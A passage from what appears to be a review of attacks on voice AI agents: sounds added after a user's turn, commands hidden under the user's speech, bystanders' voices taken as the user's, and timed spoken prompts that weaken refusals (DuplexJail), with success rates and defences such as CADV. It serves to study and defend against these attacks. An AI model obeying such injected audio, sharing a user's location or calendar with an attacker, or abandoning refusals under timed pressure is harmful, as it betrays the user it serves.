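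Agents usually wait far longer than 25 ms before ending the user's turn, so the attacker has time to start a sound first. The effect depends on whether the agent's detector classifies that sound as speech. The table shows the effect of a half-second sound that starts 25 ms after the user stops.

| Agent's silence threshold | If the detector takes the sound for speech | If the detector ignores the sound |
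|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | Turn closes at 725 ms and contains the whole sound | Turn closes at 200 ms and contains the first 175 ms |
| 500 ms | Turn closes at 1,025 ms and contains the whole sound | Turn closes at 500 ms and contains the first 475 ms |
| 800 ms | Turn closes at 1,325 ms and contains the whole sound | Turn closes at 800 ms and contains the whole sound |

Chen and colleagues either joined the sound to a recorded question or recorded both through a phone's microphone, then gave the model the audio. No live agent was deciding when to stop listening, so the results don't show whether the first 175 ms of a sound would be enough.

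The attacker also faces the same problem as the agent, because a device that reacts within 25 ms cannot distinguish the end of a turn from a pause. In the payment example, the device would play the sound after "fifty". The sound would end 525 ms into the pause, 175 ms before the user said "no, fifteen". If the agent treated the sound as speech, the turn would stay open and the sound would be in the middle of the request. Chen and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

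The paper suggests that an attacker can avoid mistaking a pause for the end of the turn by waiting for a longer silence, such as 500 ms, or by adding a detector that judges meaning. But an attacker who waits 500 ms no longer responds before an agent with the same threshold, and the delay is well beyond the 100 ms tested in the paper. An attacker probably can't keep the gap very short and also judge reliably whether the user has finished.

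The sound also delays the reply. Chen and colleagues argue that users wouldn't notice, because the total delay stays below two seconds. They add the model's own delay of 400 to 1,500 ms, the 25 ms gap and a 500 ms sound to get 925 to 1,925 ms. The upper figure should be 2,025 ms, just over their limit. The excess matters little in practice, since people often blame the network for a slow reply.

### What the success rates measure

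The researchers got the near-100% results with sounds tailored to the user's particular question, and they tested delay and length the same way. Those sounds almost never worked on a different question, so an attacker who doesn't know the question needs one sound that works for many. When the researchers prepared a sound using several sample questions and tried it on new ones, it succeeded at least 73% of the time on Qwen-Audio. That is still high, and it is the fairer figure for the attack as they describe it.

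They ran each test ten times and reported both the share of all attempts that worked and the share of questions on which at least one attempt worked. The two shares differ greatly when the sound travels over the air. The table gives the range across the eight open models, with the loudspeakers for the user's voice and the attacker's sound on opposite sides of the microphone.

| Distance from the microphone | Share of attempts that worked | Share of questions on which at least one of ten attempts worked |
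|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 66–84% | 94–100% |
| 2 metres | 40–68% | 40–92% |
| 3 metres | 22–44% | 30–70% |

A real attacker usually gets one attempt per question, so the middle column is the better guide. The tests took place in a room with air conditioning, traffic noise and conversation outside. With Qwen-Audio at one metre, the measure in the right-hand column fell from 100% to 70% when both loudspeakers stood on the same side of the microphone. Sounds that the researchers had not prepared for room echo failed every time.

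Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-Audio, a commercial OpenAI model whose parameters they could not see, with the sounds they had made for the open models. The attack worked at least once in ten attempts on 13% to 34% of questions, depending on which open model the sound was made for. When the attacker instead supplied the whole request, the success rate was 0%.

These results don't show that adding sound to someone else's turn is more powerful than controlling the whole turn, because the two attacks had different goals. The attacker who supplied the whole request wanted detailed help with something harmful, which OpenAI trains its models to refuse, while the attacker who added sound only needed the model to produce a fixed phrase. Chen and colleagues call producing a fixed phrase an easier task and note that safety training rarely covers it.

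Tests on Qwen-Audio also used eight other phrases, including insults, a false medical claim and encouragement of self-harm, and at least 88% of attempts worked. Even a fixed reply like these could badly hurt a vulnerable user. But none of the tests made an agent call a tool or change the details of a request, so they don't show that an attacker could change "fifty" to "fifty thousand" in a user's request.

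### If the sound arrives too late

Chen and colleagues claim that the attack still succeeds after the agent has begun to reply. They reason that modern agents keep taking in audio after the user's turn ends, so the agent treats the late sound as barge-in and interrupts or adjusts its answer. They cite other work on turn-taking but report no experiment of their own.

The claim is plausible for some agents. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) reports that, by default, LiveKit stops the agent after 0.5 seconds of detected speech and Pipecat, a similar framework, after 0.2 seconds. If the detector classified a half-second sound as speech, the sound would easily interrupt a Pipecat agent and might only just interrupt a LiveKit one. Altered music or rain might not be classified as speech.

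Even if the agent hears a late sound, the sound may also fail to control its response. In the experiments, the sound directly followed the question, and the model heard both before answering. A late sound would follow the question and part of an answer, and the agent might treat it as a new turn. A sound that the researchers prepared to directly follow a question may not work after part of an answer.

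Evidence from ordinary conversation suggests that speech arriving after a reply has begun often affects the reply, but not reliably. In *Continue, Adapt, or Yield*, Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded listeners' remarks to PersonaPlex, a full-duplex model based on Moshi, while it was speaking. When the listener tried to take the floor, the model stopped in 31 of 61 cases, adapted what it was saying in 20, and carried on unchanged in 10. When the listener offered help, such as a missing word or a correction, it carried on unchanged in 28 of 66 cases. These figures exclude cases in which the model wasn't speaking when the remark began. An AI model scored the responses and agreed with a human reviewer about three-quarters of the time. The remarks were natural speech from cooperative people, so a sound designed to control a model could be more or less effective.

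### Defences against added sound

Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of defence. Most had little effect on added sound.

Two of the defenses changed the instructions given to the model. One added a reminder to respond responsibly, and the other added examples of harmful requests being refused. On Qwen2-Audio, the spoken order and its sped-up version still worked every time against both defenses. Both did better against the disguised versions. With the examples, altered harmless speech worked at least once in ten attempts on 10% of questions, down from 100%, and altered music did so on 22.9%.

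The second kind of defence checked the conversation for unsafe content. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, detected none of the attacks. This is unsurprising because the user's request was harmless and the reply was a refusal with one swear word. The classifier is built to detect dangerous content, but the fault here was that the model had followed the attacker's words.

The third altered the audio before the model received it. Compressing the recording or adding noise can destroy the fine detail that engineered sounds often depend on, but the attack still worked more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may be vulnerable to any speech added to a user's turn, since some of the original recordings worked without special preparation. If so, altering the audio would leave much of the problem unsolved.

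None of these defences used timing or the speaker's identity. An agent could, for example, check whether the last half-second of a turn came from the same voice as the rest. That might catch a command added in another voice, though music mixed into the turn could be harder to remove.

Stronger defences can also make a voice agent refuse more harmless requests. Feng and colleagues measured this effect in their comparison of other audio attacks, though they did not test sound added after a user's turn. A defensive instruction cut the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 6.4% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%. VoiceShield, a separate classifier, had a smaller effect on both, with an attack success rate of 16.5% and a refusal rate of 30.7%.

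### Newer results

GPT-4o-Audio is now an old model. The closest newer work is *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack called AudioHijack. Here too, the attacker does not need to know the user's words, but alters a recording that the user gives the model, such as a meeting or a song. The attack does not depend on timing, so it falls outside the definition of a turn-taking attack.

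It does fill one gap left by AudioJailbreak, because the altered recordings made models call tools, triggering web searches, file downloads and emails containing the user's calendar entries. Average success rates across 13 open models ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the type of misbehaviour. Three commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral misused tools in 41% to 65% of tests when given recordings that had worked on open models.

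The defences tested had mixed results. Asking the model to check its own reply against the user's request caught only 28% of attacks. A detector that compared the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request caught 93%, but this fell to 69% when the attacker adapted to it. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a commercial model don't normally have.

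It is not yet known whether an attacker could trigger the same tool calls by playing a short sound after someone's spoken request. AudioHijack's recordings generally needed to be about ten seconds long to work well, far longer than the usual gap at the end of a turn. No published work appears to test AudioJailbreak against a live full-duplex agent such as GPT-Live.

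## Can an agent be made to obey a voice that is not its user's?

In a text chat, each message arrives with the name of the account that sent it. A microphone combines all the sound that reaches it into one unlabeled signal, so a voice agent has to judge from the sound itself who said what. An agent that skips this step can treat a stranger's words as part of its user's turn.

### How two speakers become one request

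Suppose the clinic's caller says "Book me in for Thursday" and a colleague nearby adds "no, Friday". In a cascaded agent, voice activity detection picks up both voices, and the speech recogniser transcribes their words in order. Unless another component labels the speakers, the language model receives "Book me in for Thursday, no, Friday". That text reads like one person correcting themselves, so booking Friday is a reasonable response.

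A native speech model receives both voices and could detect the change of speaker, but often doesn't. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked which company developed the Xbox. When a second person suggested asking about the PlayStation instead, the open model Kimi-Audio answered only that Sony had developed the PlayStation. In another case, a user had started asking GPT-4o's audio model about a baseball team when someone else offered to double-check something first. The model told the second person to go ahead and didn't answer the user's question.

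An agent can recognise its user's voice and still respond to speech meant for someone else. *Hierarchical Acoustic-Semantic Modeling* (2026) reports that Lychee-FD, a full-duplex model, stopped mid-explanation when its user asked a roommate about food, and then tried to answer the question. A speaker check would not have prevented this, because the voice was the user's own. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, lists this error and mistaking one speaker for another among those that assistants make when several people are present.

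### The same words in one voice and in two

Lee and colleagues built two tests to check whether models rely on words or on voices. TPI-Test has 2,000 recordings in which a second person interrupts the user. Janus-Test has 2,000 recordings in which a single speaker says something that could be read as either an interruption or a self-correction. Some wordings appear in both tests, and for those a model can tell only from the voices whether anyone interrupted.

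The team also produced TPI-Train, a set of 88,000 training examples. About 80,000 contain two voices and cover 26 kinds of interruption, from supplying a forgotten name to changing the subject. The other 8,000 or so repeat ambiguous wordings in the user's voice alone. The answers in the set take account of the second person's remark only if it helps with what the user wants.

The table shows how often a model treated the recording as an interruption and followed this rule in its reply. In the one-voice test, nobody interrupts, so every such reply is a mistake. The last four rows show the same model before and after training.

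| Model | Two voices (higher is better) | One voice (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-audio | 21% | 9% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, before training | 24% | 12% |
| Trained on two-voice examples | 82% | 86% |
| Ordinary one-user conversations added | 82% | 67% |
| Matched one-voice examples also added | 83% | 16% |

After training on two-voice examples alone, the model handled 82% of the interruptions correctly, but it also responded to an interruption in 86% of the recordings that had none. It relied mostly on the wording of an interruption rather than the change of voice. Ordinary conversations only partly corrected this. The matched examples cut the mistakes to 16% because the model could tell them apart only by sound.

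The untrained models made few mistakes when only one person spoke because they rarely treated anything as an interruption. ChatGPT-4o-audio gave almost the same replies to matched recordings whether one person spoke or two, and the replies scored 0.93 on a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1.

Telling a model about the second speaker helped only a little. The researchers told the untrained Qwen model that several people were in the room and whether to use or ignore the second speaker's remark in each recording. Its score rose from 24% to 37%, and its replies became slightly less helpful.

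Nearly all the test speech is synthetic. On 100 real recordings from meetings, a television comedy and the team's own sessions, training raised the score from 17% to 60%. The models replied in text after hearing the whole recording, so the study doesn't cover full-duplex conversation.

The rule for using helpful remarks suits a household better than a payment service. In one training scenario, a user sets a reminder for a parent's birthday and someone else corrects the date. An agent that accepts such corrections could also accept a bystander's false correction to the amount of a payment. Lu and colleagues mention a similar filter for third-party speech, in which a language model judges whether the speech is relevant. An attacker could get past it by saying something relevant.

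### Knowing who spoke and who may decide

Newer models still rely heavily on words. *HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested 20 models on recordings of meetings and other conversations. One task was to identify two sentences spoken by the same person. The researchers then replaced the voice in one sentence, which changed the right answer but not the transcript.

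Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96.2% of the questions correctly on the original recordings, but got both versions right only 47.6% of the time. For GPT-4o's audio model, the figures were 80.0% and 15.7%. A model that ignored voices completely would never get both versions right, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was using them some of the time, but much less often than you would expect from its score on the original recordings.

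An agent can also know who is speaking and still obey the wrong person. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on scripted conversations with two or three speakers. In some, a participant asked for an action that only another participant could authorise. In English, GPT Realtime 2.1 at its highest reasoning setting handled 86.5% of these cases correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.0%.

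To separate mishearing from poor judgement, the researchers replaced the audio with a transcript that named each speaker. On these cases and another set about keeping secrets, the two Gemini models improved by at most 10.4 percentage points and still failed 10% to 22% of the time. Smaller open models improved much more, which suggests that their main difficulty was identifying the speaker from audio. Even with the transcript, open models carried out the action in 33.3% of cases where the person in charge had expressed no view.

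### Commands played under the user's speech

A hostile bystander can exploit the same confusion by playing a command while the user is talking. This is audio prompt injection, which means placing instructions in sound that the agent treats as its user's. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Piggybacking on Perception* with a benchmark called AudioAgentSecurity. The attacker has only black-box access and does not control what the user says. This counts as a turn-taking attack because the agent assigns a stranger's command to the user's turn.

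The researchers mixed ordinary requests with harmful commands in eight settings, including home security, banking and navigation. They disguised the commands in ten ways and played the mixtures to 11 models that could call more than 50 simulated tools. Another AI model judged whether each agent had followed the attacker, the user or both. A success means that the agent chose the attacker's action in a simulation, but a real bank might still refuse a transfer that the agent requested.

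Without an attack, the models completed 76.0% of the users' requests on average. The table gives the averages under each method.

| How the attacker disguised the command | Attack success rate | User's requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 81.6% | 11.6% |
| Pulsed sound | 75.5% | 18.3% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 17.1% |
| Very high frequencies | 70.6% | 34.3% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 27.8% |
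| Noise-like texture | 49.0% | 18.1% |
| Altered speed | 42.3% | 27.1% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 33.0% | 33.1% |
| Inverted frequencies | 7.6% | 42.2% |
| Whisper | 5.8% | 22.6% |
| Average | 49.4% | 25.2% |

The attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time on average, ranging from 27.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69.1% against Gemini 3 Pro.

The whisper and inverted-frequency attacks mostly failed to make the agents obey the attacker, but they still interfered with users' requests. Under the whisper attack, the agents obeyed the attacker in 5.8% of trials and completed only 22.6% of the users' requests. Attacks with low success rates can therefore still be useful to someone who only wants to disrupt the conversation.

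A completed request doesn't show that the agent ignored the attacker, either. When the attack used very high frequencies, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker in 86.5% of trials and completed the user's request in 51.0%. If both figures cover the same trials, it did both in at least 37.5% of them. A user who gets the right answer has little reason to check whether the agent did anything else.

The attacker doesn't need precise timing. In an analysis of 2,000 mixtures, the attack success rate held steady or rose as the command covered more of the user's speech. The completion rate for the user's own request fell, often to below 20% when the command covered more than three-quarters of the user's speech.

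The opening words of the command mattered more. Liu and colleagues tried six kinds of opening, and the most effective, which implied that an earlier task had finished, succeeded 60.8% of the time. That wording may mark a boundary that is missing from the audio, so the agent treats the command as the next instruction. The least effective kind imitated the model's own reasoning and succeeded 19.7% of the time.

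### Tests with loudspeakers and people

The main results come from digitally mixed audio, which cannot show whether a phone would pick up an attack in a room. This limitation matters most for ultrasound attacks, which rely on microphone imperfections to turn inaudible sound into a signal the agent can process.

Liu and colleagues therefore ran smaller tests over the air. From half a metre away, the attacks succeeded on average 69% of the time with the loudspeaker directly in front of the device and 28% with it 90 degrees to the side. They also tested the foreign-language attack on three models at four distances between two and five metres, and it succeeded in 10 of the 12 combinations. These 12 individual outcomes are too few to give a reliable rate for any distance.

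The team also asked 20 volunteers from its laboratory to use a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent. The volunteers requested the weather and a travel route while the researchers played attacks without telling them when. Ultrasonic and other inaudible attacks succeeded about 60% of the time and few people noticed them, but the attacker needed a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker. People often noticed the pulsed and noise-like sounds. When dialect or a similar disguise was used, they might hear a voice without understanding the command.

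In one demonstration, the phone turned on location sharing and texted the link to the attacker. The researchers reported their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams, but don't say that either company confirmed or fixed the problem.

### Does better hearing make an agent easier to hijack?

Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest model to hijack, and it completed 93.0% of ordinary requests without an attack, among the highest rates. The hardest to hijack was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which completed the fewest ordinary requests, 42.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that advanced models' better audio processing may also make them more sensitive to hidden commands.

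Across the 11 models, the attack success rate tends to rise with the share of ordinary requests completed. The linear correlation is about 0.8, or about 0.6 without Flash-Lite. Qwen3-Omni-Flash is the clearest exception. It completed 93.5% of ordinary requests, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro, but its attack success rate was 45.1%, below average. Completing a request also requires the model to choose the right tool and fill in the details, as well as hear the request correctly.

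The results for individual methods support the suggestion better. The attack success rates of Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Omni-Flash differed by only 10.5 percentage points for ultrasound, but by 48 points for altered speed and 39.5 points for scrambled frequencies. This pattern would be expected if Gemini 3 Pro were better at making out distorted speech. The published scores combine how well a model makes out the hidden commands with how often it obeys them. A direct test would measure how well each model transcribes the commands on their own, and then how often it obeys the ones it can transcribe.

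Better hearing could also help an agent resist, if it includes telling voices apart. When Xiong and colleagues played an unrelated remark while a model was answering, Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered acceptably in 86.5% of English cases, compared with 43.6% for Qwen3-Omni-30B. Stronger models mostly did better on this measure. The remarks weren't commands, so Gemini 3.1 Pro might still obey a hostile command. But making out faint words and working out who said them seem to be separate abilities, and Lee and colleagues' results show that training can improve the second.

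### Separating the voices and comparing them

Liu and colleagues propose a defence called CADV, short for Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification, which checks the sound before the agent acts on it. It works in three steps:

1. A separation model splits the recording into the dominant voice, which it assumes is the user's, and whatever else is there. If the second track is loud enough, the check continues.
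2. A speaker-recognition model turns each track into a set of numbers describing the voice and measures how similar they are.
3. A speech recogniser transcribes the second track to see whether it contains a possible command or only laughter and other sounds without meaning.

CADV blocks the input only if all three steps point to an attack. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice, so it's practical for shared devices.

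CADV lowered the success rate of all ten attack methods, and the average fell from 49.4% to about 13.9%. It worked best on very high frequencies, where the rate fell from 70.6% to 2.3%. Ultrasonic attacks still succeeded 34.0% of the time and foreign-language commands 29.0%. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, CADV did better than two defences that relied on instructions to the model.

CADV wrongly blocks harmless requests more often in some places than in others. The researchers measured this by mixing harmless requests with recorded background sound, using 200 recordings for each place, and counting how many CADV blocked.

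| Background | Requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| Station | 0% |
| Street traffic | 0.5% |
| Bus | 1% |
| Park | 1.5% |
| Cafeteria | 14% |
| Office meeting | 35% |

In a meeting, people other than the user also say meaningful things. The third step makes this problem worse because it checks only whether the transcript is long enough and free of certain filler sounds, so "Shall we break for lunch?" could pass as a command.

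At that rate, most alarms in a meeting would be false. If attackers targeted 10 of every 1,000 requests, CADV would block about 347 of the 990 harmless ones and catch at most 10 attacks. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm after an alarm, though they acknowledge that this would be a burden. If the confirmation is spoken, an attacker could also supply the "yes", as in the Echo attack.

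CADV is likely to fail against a recording or a good clone of the user's voice, because both tracks would sound like the same person. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it. Comparing the tracks can also show only that two people spoke, not which one is the user. If a loudspeaker drowned out the user, CADV would probably mistake the attacker's voice for the user's. It might still block the input, but it couldn't identify which request the agent should keep.

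A stored record of each user's voice could help with that last problem. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) gives a language model a separate module for recognising and remembering speakers. The system scored 96.6% and 79.4% on two speaker tasks, beating every model in the comparison that worked directly from the audio. But a cloned voice could fool this module too, and a correctly identified speaker may still lack permission. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security in audio agents, points out that filtering out surrounding speech does not prove who is speaking or that they are allowed to trigger an action.

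### Hidden instructions that need no particular timing

Some attacks hide an instruction in sound that doesn't contain a second voice. AudioHijack's changes to a recording resemble the natural echo of a room, so CADV would probably find no second speaker to compare. Chen and colleagues also tested how well the attack works when only 15 seconds of a longer recording are altered. They had white-box access to a small open model, Gemma-3n, and tried to make it behave as if it couldn't hear the audio. This worked in 97% of trials with a one-minute recording and 58% with a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%.

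Asking the user for confirmation gave some protection. When the hidden instruction was to look up the user's calendar and email the contents, two open models complied in 95% and 83% of trials. A third, Voxtral-Mini, often asked before sending the email, and the attack succeeded in 59% of trials.

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) used background noise instead of a recording supplied by the user. With white-box access to Qwen2-Audio, they produced short noises that the model interpreted as a wake phrase or as an order to delete calendar events or send money. They designed the noise to tolerate shifts in time, so the attacker doesn't have to time it exactly. The attack works because the model attributes the noise to its user, as a smart speaker might do with a stranger's shout.

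The noises produced the intended words every time when they were fed to the model as files. The researchers also played noise from a laptop, recorded it on a phone and gave the recording to the model, with the same result in all ten samples. Telling the model to ignore background noise made no difference when the target was the wake phrase. However, the model only had to write the words. No user was speaking over the noises, and no agent deleted an event or sent money.

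A second kind of noise, played alongside a user's speech, made the model mishear the user. In tests with audio files, the word error rate was 55% with the louder version of this noise and 21% with random noise of similar strength.

Processing the sound before it reaches the model stopped some of these attacks. For the wake-phrase noise, compressing the phone recording with a neural audio codec, which rebuilds the sound from a compact code, cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% at every setting tested. Ordinary noise reduction worked only at full strength. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about the compression could probably design noise to survive it.

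## Can well-timed speech weaken an agent's refusals?

A hostile user can make a harmful request openly and talk over the agent's refusal once it begins. They can also time a pause so that the harmful part of the request arrives after the agent has started to answer. Researchers have tried both approaches on open full-duplex models. Both can produce more harmful replies, but the effect varies greatly between models and is sometimes reversed.

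### Why a spoken refusal can change partway through

A text chatbot usually finishes a refusal before the user replies to it. A spoken refusal can last several seconds, and a full-duplex model composes it while speaking. At Moshi's 80 ms per step, a four-second refusal takes 50 steps. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* that each step depends on the newest slice of the user's audio, the model's own output from the previous step, and the conversation so far. Once a model has begun to refuse, its own words make further refusal likely, but the response can still change because the model processes the user's new words before it finishes the sentence.

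How the user's words enter the model may matter too. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?*, built two versions of a full-duplex system around the same small language model. One merges the user's speech with the model's own output at every step, as Moshi and FLM-Audio do. This is called channel fusion. The other keeps the user's speech in a separate memory, which the model reads from as it generates its answer. When the fused version failed to stop for an interruption, it often continued incoherently and seemed to blend the user's words into its answer. The version with a separate memory usually finished its original answer intact.

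This kind of blending could plausibly steer a refusal, but Lu and colleagues didn't test harmful requests, and they describe the pattern from examples without measuring how often it occurs. The version with separate memory answered fewer spoken questions correctly and responded properly to 32% of interruptions, compared with 72% for the fused version.

An interruption can also fail because the model misses the start of it. Chang and colleagues found that PersonaPlex, the Moshi-based model, needed about 0.6 seconds after an interruption to shift internally from producing speech to following the user's, a lag they call "state inertia". To measure its effect, they asked short questions whose meaning depended on the first word. PersonaPlex answered 49% correctly when it hadn't been talking beforehand and 28% when the question interrupted it. Adjusting the model's internal activity at the moment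 of interruption raised the score from 28% to 45%.

A hostile interruption could lose its opening words in the same way, so state inertia should make interrupting less effective than waiting for the model to finish. A fix that helps a model process its user's corrections might also help it process an attacker's prompt, though Chang and colleagues didn't test that.

### The DuplexJail experiments

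Roh and colleagues ran the most direct test, DuplexJail, on four open models. One was PersonaPlex (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026), which takes its role from written instructions and its voice from a speech sample. Another was PersonaPlex-RL, a version trained further in turn-taking by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its developers want. The other two were FLM-Audio and BayLing-Duplex.

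The researchers used 720 harmful requests, 520 from the AdvBench collection and 200 from HarmBench. After each request they played one of three short recorded prompts, none of them tailored to the request. The prompts adapt an attack on text models in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In DuplexJail, the words arrive as the user's speech, and the attacker does not edit the model's output.

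Each prompt arrived at one of these moments:

- as soon as the request ended;
- 0.5 or 1.0 seconds after that;
- at the first sign of refusal in the text that the model writes alongside its speech;
- after the reply, once the model had been silent for 0.9 seconds.

The team transcribed everything the model said and had a classifier judge whether the transcript as a whole was a harmful response to the request. The table gives the attack success rate for the most effective of the three prompts, averaged over three runs.

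| Model and requests | No prompt | At request's end | After 0.5 s | After 1.0 s | At first sign of refusal | After the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex, AdvBench | 6.5% | 29.3% | 38.2% | 40.3% | 35.6% | 31.2% |
| PersonaPlex-RL, AdvBench | 9.4% | 39.9% | 46.2% | 48.7% | 48.6% | 37.9% |
| FLM-Audio, AdvBench | 19.3% | 15.1% | 13.3% | 18.6% | 18.7% | 20.2% |
| BayLing-Duplex, AdvBench | 41.2% | 34.2% | 21.6% | 15.3% | – | 40.3% |
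| PersonaPlex, HarmBench | 11.0% | 19.5% | 25.7% | 20.5% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| PersonaPlex-RL, HarmBench | 14.7% | 30.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 30.2% | 28.3% |
| FLM-Audio, HarmBench | 6.5% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| BayLing-Duplex, HarmBench | 31.3% | 20.0% | 13.7% | 8.8% | – | 25.7% |

The "no prompt" rates are a poor guide to which model is safest, because both PersonaPlex models had a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, while FLM-Audio and BayLing-Duplex did not. FLM-Audio's released interface doesn't accept such instructions, and BayLing-Duplex produced faulty output when given one. Each model is best compared with its own baseline.

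On AdvBench, the prompt made PersonaPlex about six times as likely to give a harmful response, and PersonaPlex-RL about five times as likely. The increases on HarmBench were much smaller, at most 14.7 percentage points for PersonaPlex and 15.5 for PersonaPlex-RL. The HarmBench figures are probably the better estimate of what an attacker could expect, because Roh and colleagues chose their prompts by testing candidates on PersonaPlex with AdvBench requests.

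All the audio was synthetic speech in one voice, fed to the models as a digital signal. Nobody has reported the same test over the air or on a commercial agent such as GPT-Live.

### The words matter more than the interruption

The last column of the table is the most important comparison because its prompt is only an ordinary follow-up. On AdvBench, the follow-up took PersonaPlex from 6.5% to 31.2% without any interruption, and interrupting after one second added another 9.1 percentage points. For PersonaPlex-RL, the follow-up added 28.5 points and the interruption a further 10.8. In both cases, nearly three-quarters of the total increase came from the follow-up itself and did not depend on interrupting the agent.

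On HarmBench, the extra benefit mostly disappears. Interrupting PersonaPlex after 0.5 seconds beat the follow-up by 2.0 points, but the standard deviation between runs at that delay was 4.6 points. Interrupting after one second did worse than the follow-up. With PersonaPlex-RL, the follow-up beat both fixed delays, and speaking as soon as the request ended did as well as waiting for a refusal.

The screening of candidate prompts also shows that interrupting a refusal isn't enough by itself to weaken it. Roh and colleagues list eight prompts that they played to PersonaPlex at the first sign of refusal. One raised the rate of harmful responses from 6.2% to 37.9%, but four others lowered it, one of them to zero.

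The attacker also doesn't need split-second timing. The team tried delays from 0.5 to 10 seconds on AdvBench. Both PersonaPlex models were most vulnerable at about one second, but they stayed above their starting rates at the later delays. Reading the model's text to catch the refusal gave no advantage over a fixed delay on AdvBench, so an attacker doesn't need to read it.

The most effective prompt barely affected FLM-Audio, but a different one, played half a second after the request, raised the rate of harmful responses from 19.3% to 29.6% on AdvBench and from 6.5% to 20.2% on HarmBench. When the same prompt came one second after the request, both rates were slightly below their starting points. This is the clearest timing effect in the study. The prompt seems to have worked mainly when it began before the answer did, so the model may have treated it as the end of the request rather than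 as an interruption. In recordings without a prompt, FLM-Audio had started talking by 0.5 seconds in only 5.4% of trials, compared with 78.8% by one second.

FLM-Audio's general resistance also makes channel fusion a less likely explanation. Like Moshi, FLM-Audio merges the user's speech with its own output, yet the prompt that worked so well on the PersonaPlex models hardly affected it. The models' training probably matters at least as much as their architecture.

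### What a whole transcript can and cannot show

The scoring doesn't show whether the rise from 6.5% to 40.3% came from refusals that turned into help. The classifier gave one verdict on each complete transcript, so a model that refused and then gave in would count the same as one that never refused. A fixed delay adds to the uncertainty, because the model may not have started refusing by 0.5 or 1.0 seconds.

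The trials in which the prompt waited for a refusal phrase give a rough lower limit on how often such a phrase and harmful content appeared in the same trial. With PersonaPlex on AdvBench, the phrase appeared in about 84% of trials, and 35.6% of all trials ended in a harmful transcript. Even if all of the 16% without the phrase were harmful, at least about 20% of trials must have contained both. Without a prompt, the share containing both could not have exceeded 6.5%, because only 6.5% of transcripts were harmful. The agent therefore probably did go on to produce harmful content after some refusals. However, the order in which the phrase and the harmful content appeared is uncertain, and a phrase like "I can't" also appears in sentences that aren't refusals.

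With BayLing-Duplex, by contrast, a prompt one second after the request cut the rate of harmful responses on AdvBench from 41.2% to 15.3%. Roh and colleagues caution that the interruption may simply have suppressed or shortened what the model said. That explanation fits the results at different timings. The rate fell most when the prompt arrived while the model would normally be answering, and hardly at all when the answer was already complete. A model that stops halfway through a dangerous explanation scores well on this measure without having refused, and the user could ask it to go on.

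To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have to score the speech before and after the interruption separately and record how much of each there was.

### Why another benchmark found almost no effect

Earlier results seem to contradict DuplexJail. *MTR-DuplexBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) arranged AdvBench requests into 100 conversations of ten each. In one version the user waited for each answer to finish, and in the other the user interrupted between a quarter and halfway through it. The table gives the share of requests refused, averaged over all ten rounds.

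| Agent | User waits | User interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| Freeze-Omni | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| VocalNet | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Cascaded agent using GPT-4o | 97.2% | 97.8% |

Interruptions made no real difference to refusals in MTR-DuplexBench, probably mainly because of what the user said when interrupting. Every interruption was a new harmful request, unrelated to the one before, so the model could drop its current refusal and start another. In DuplexJail, the interruption pressed for an answer to the original request. The two findings are consistent once this difference in wording is considered, since half the prompts in Roh and colleagues' screening also failed to weaken PersonaPlex's refusals.

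The benchmarks also share no models. Only Moshi and Freeze-Omni are full-duplex. Zhang and colleagues assumed that VocalNet, which is half-duplex, and the cascaded agent would fall silent as soon as the user spoke. If an agent always stops and then answers the latest request, the user can't steer a half-finished refusal.

Moshi's 91% refusal rate needs a further caution, because some of those refusals may have been confused replies. GPT-4o judged each reply by whether it contained anything that would satisfy the harmful request, so an irrelevant or garbled reply counted as a refusal. Even on harmless questions, Moshi's success rate was 68% in the first round and averaged only 41.9% over ten rounds.

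### Revealing the harmful part late

A user can exploit timing without interrupting the agent. For example, they might ask for help drafting a news piece, pause, and only then give the subject. A full-duplex model may take the pause for the end of the turn and agree to help before it hears the subject.

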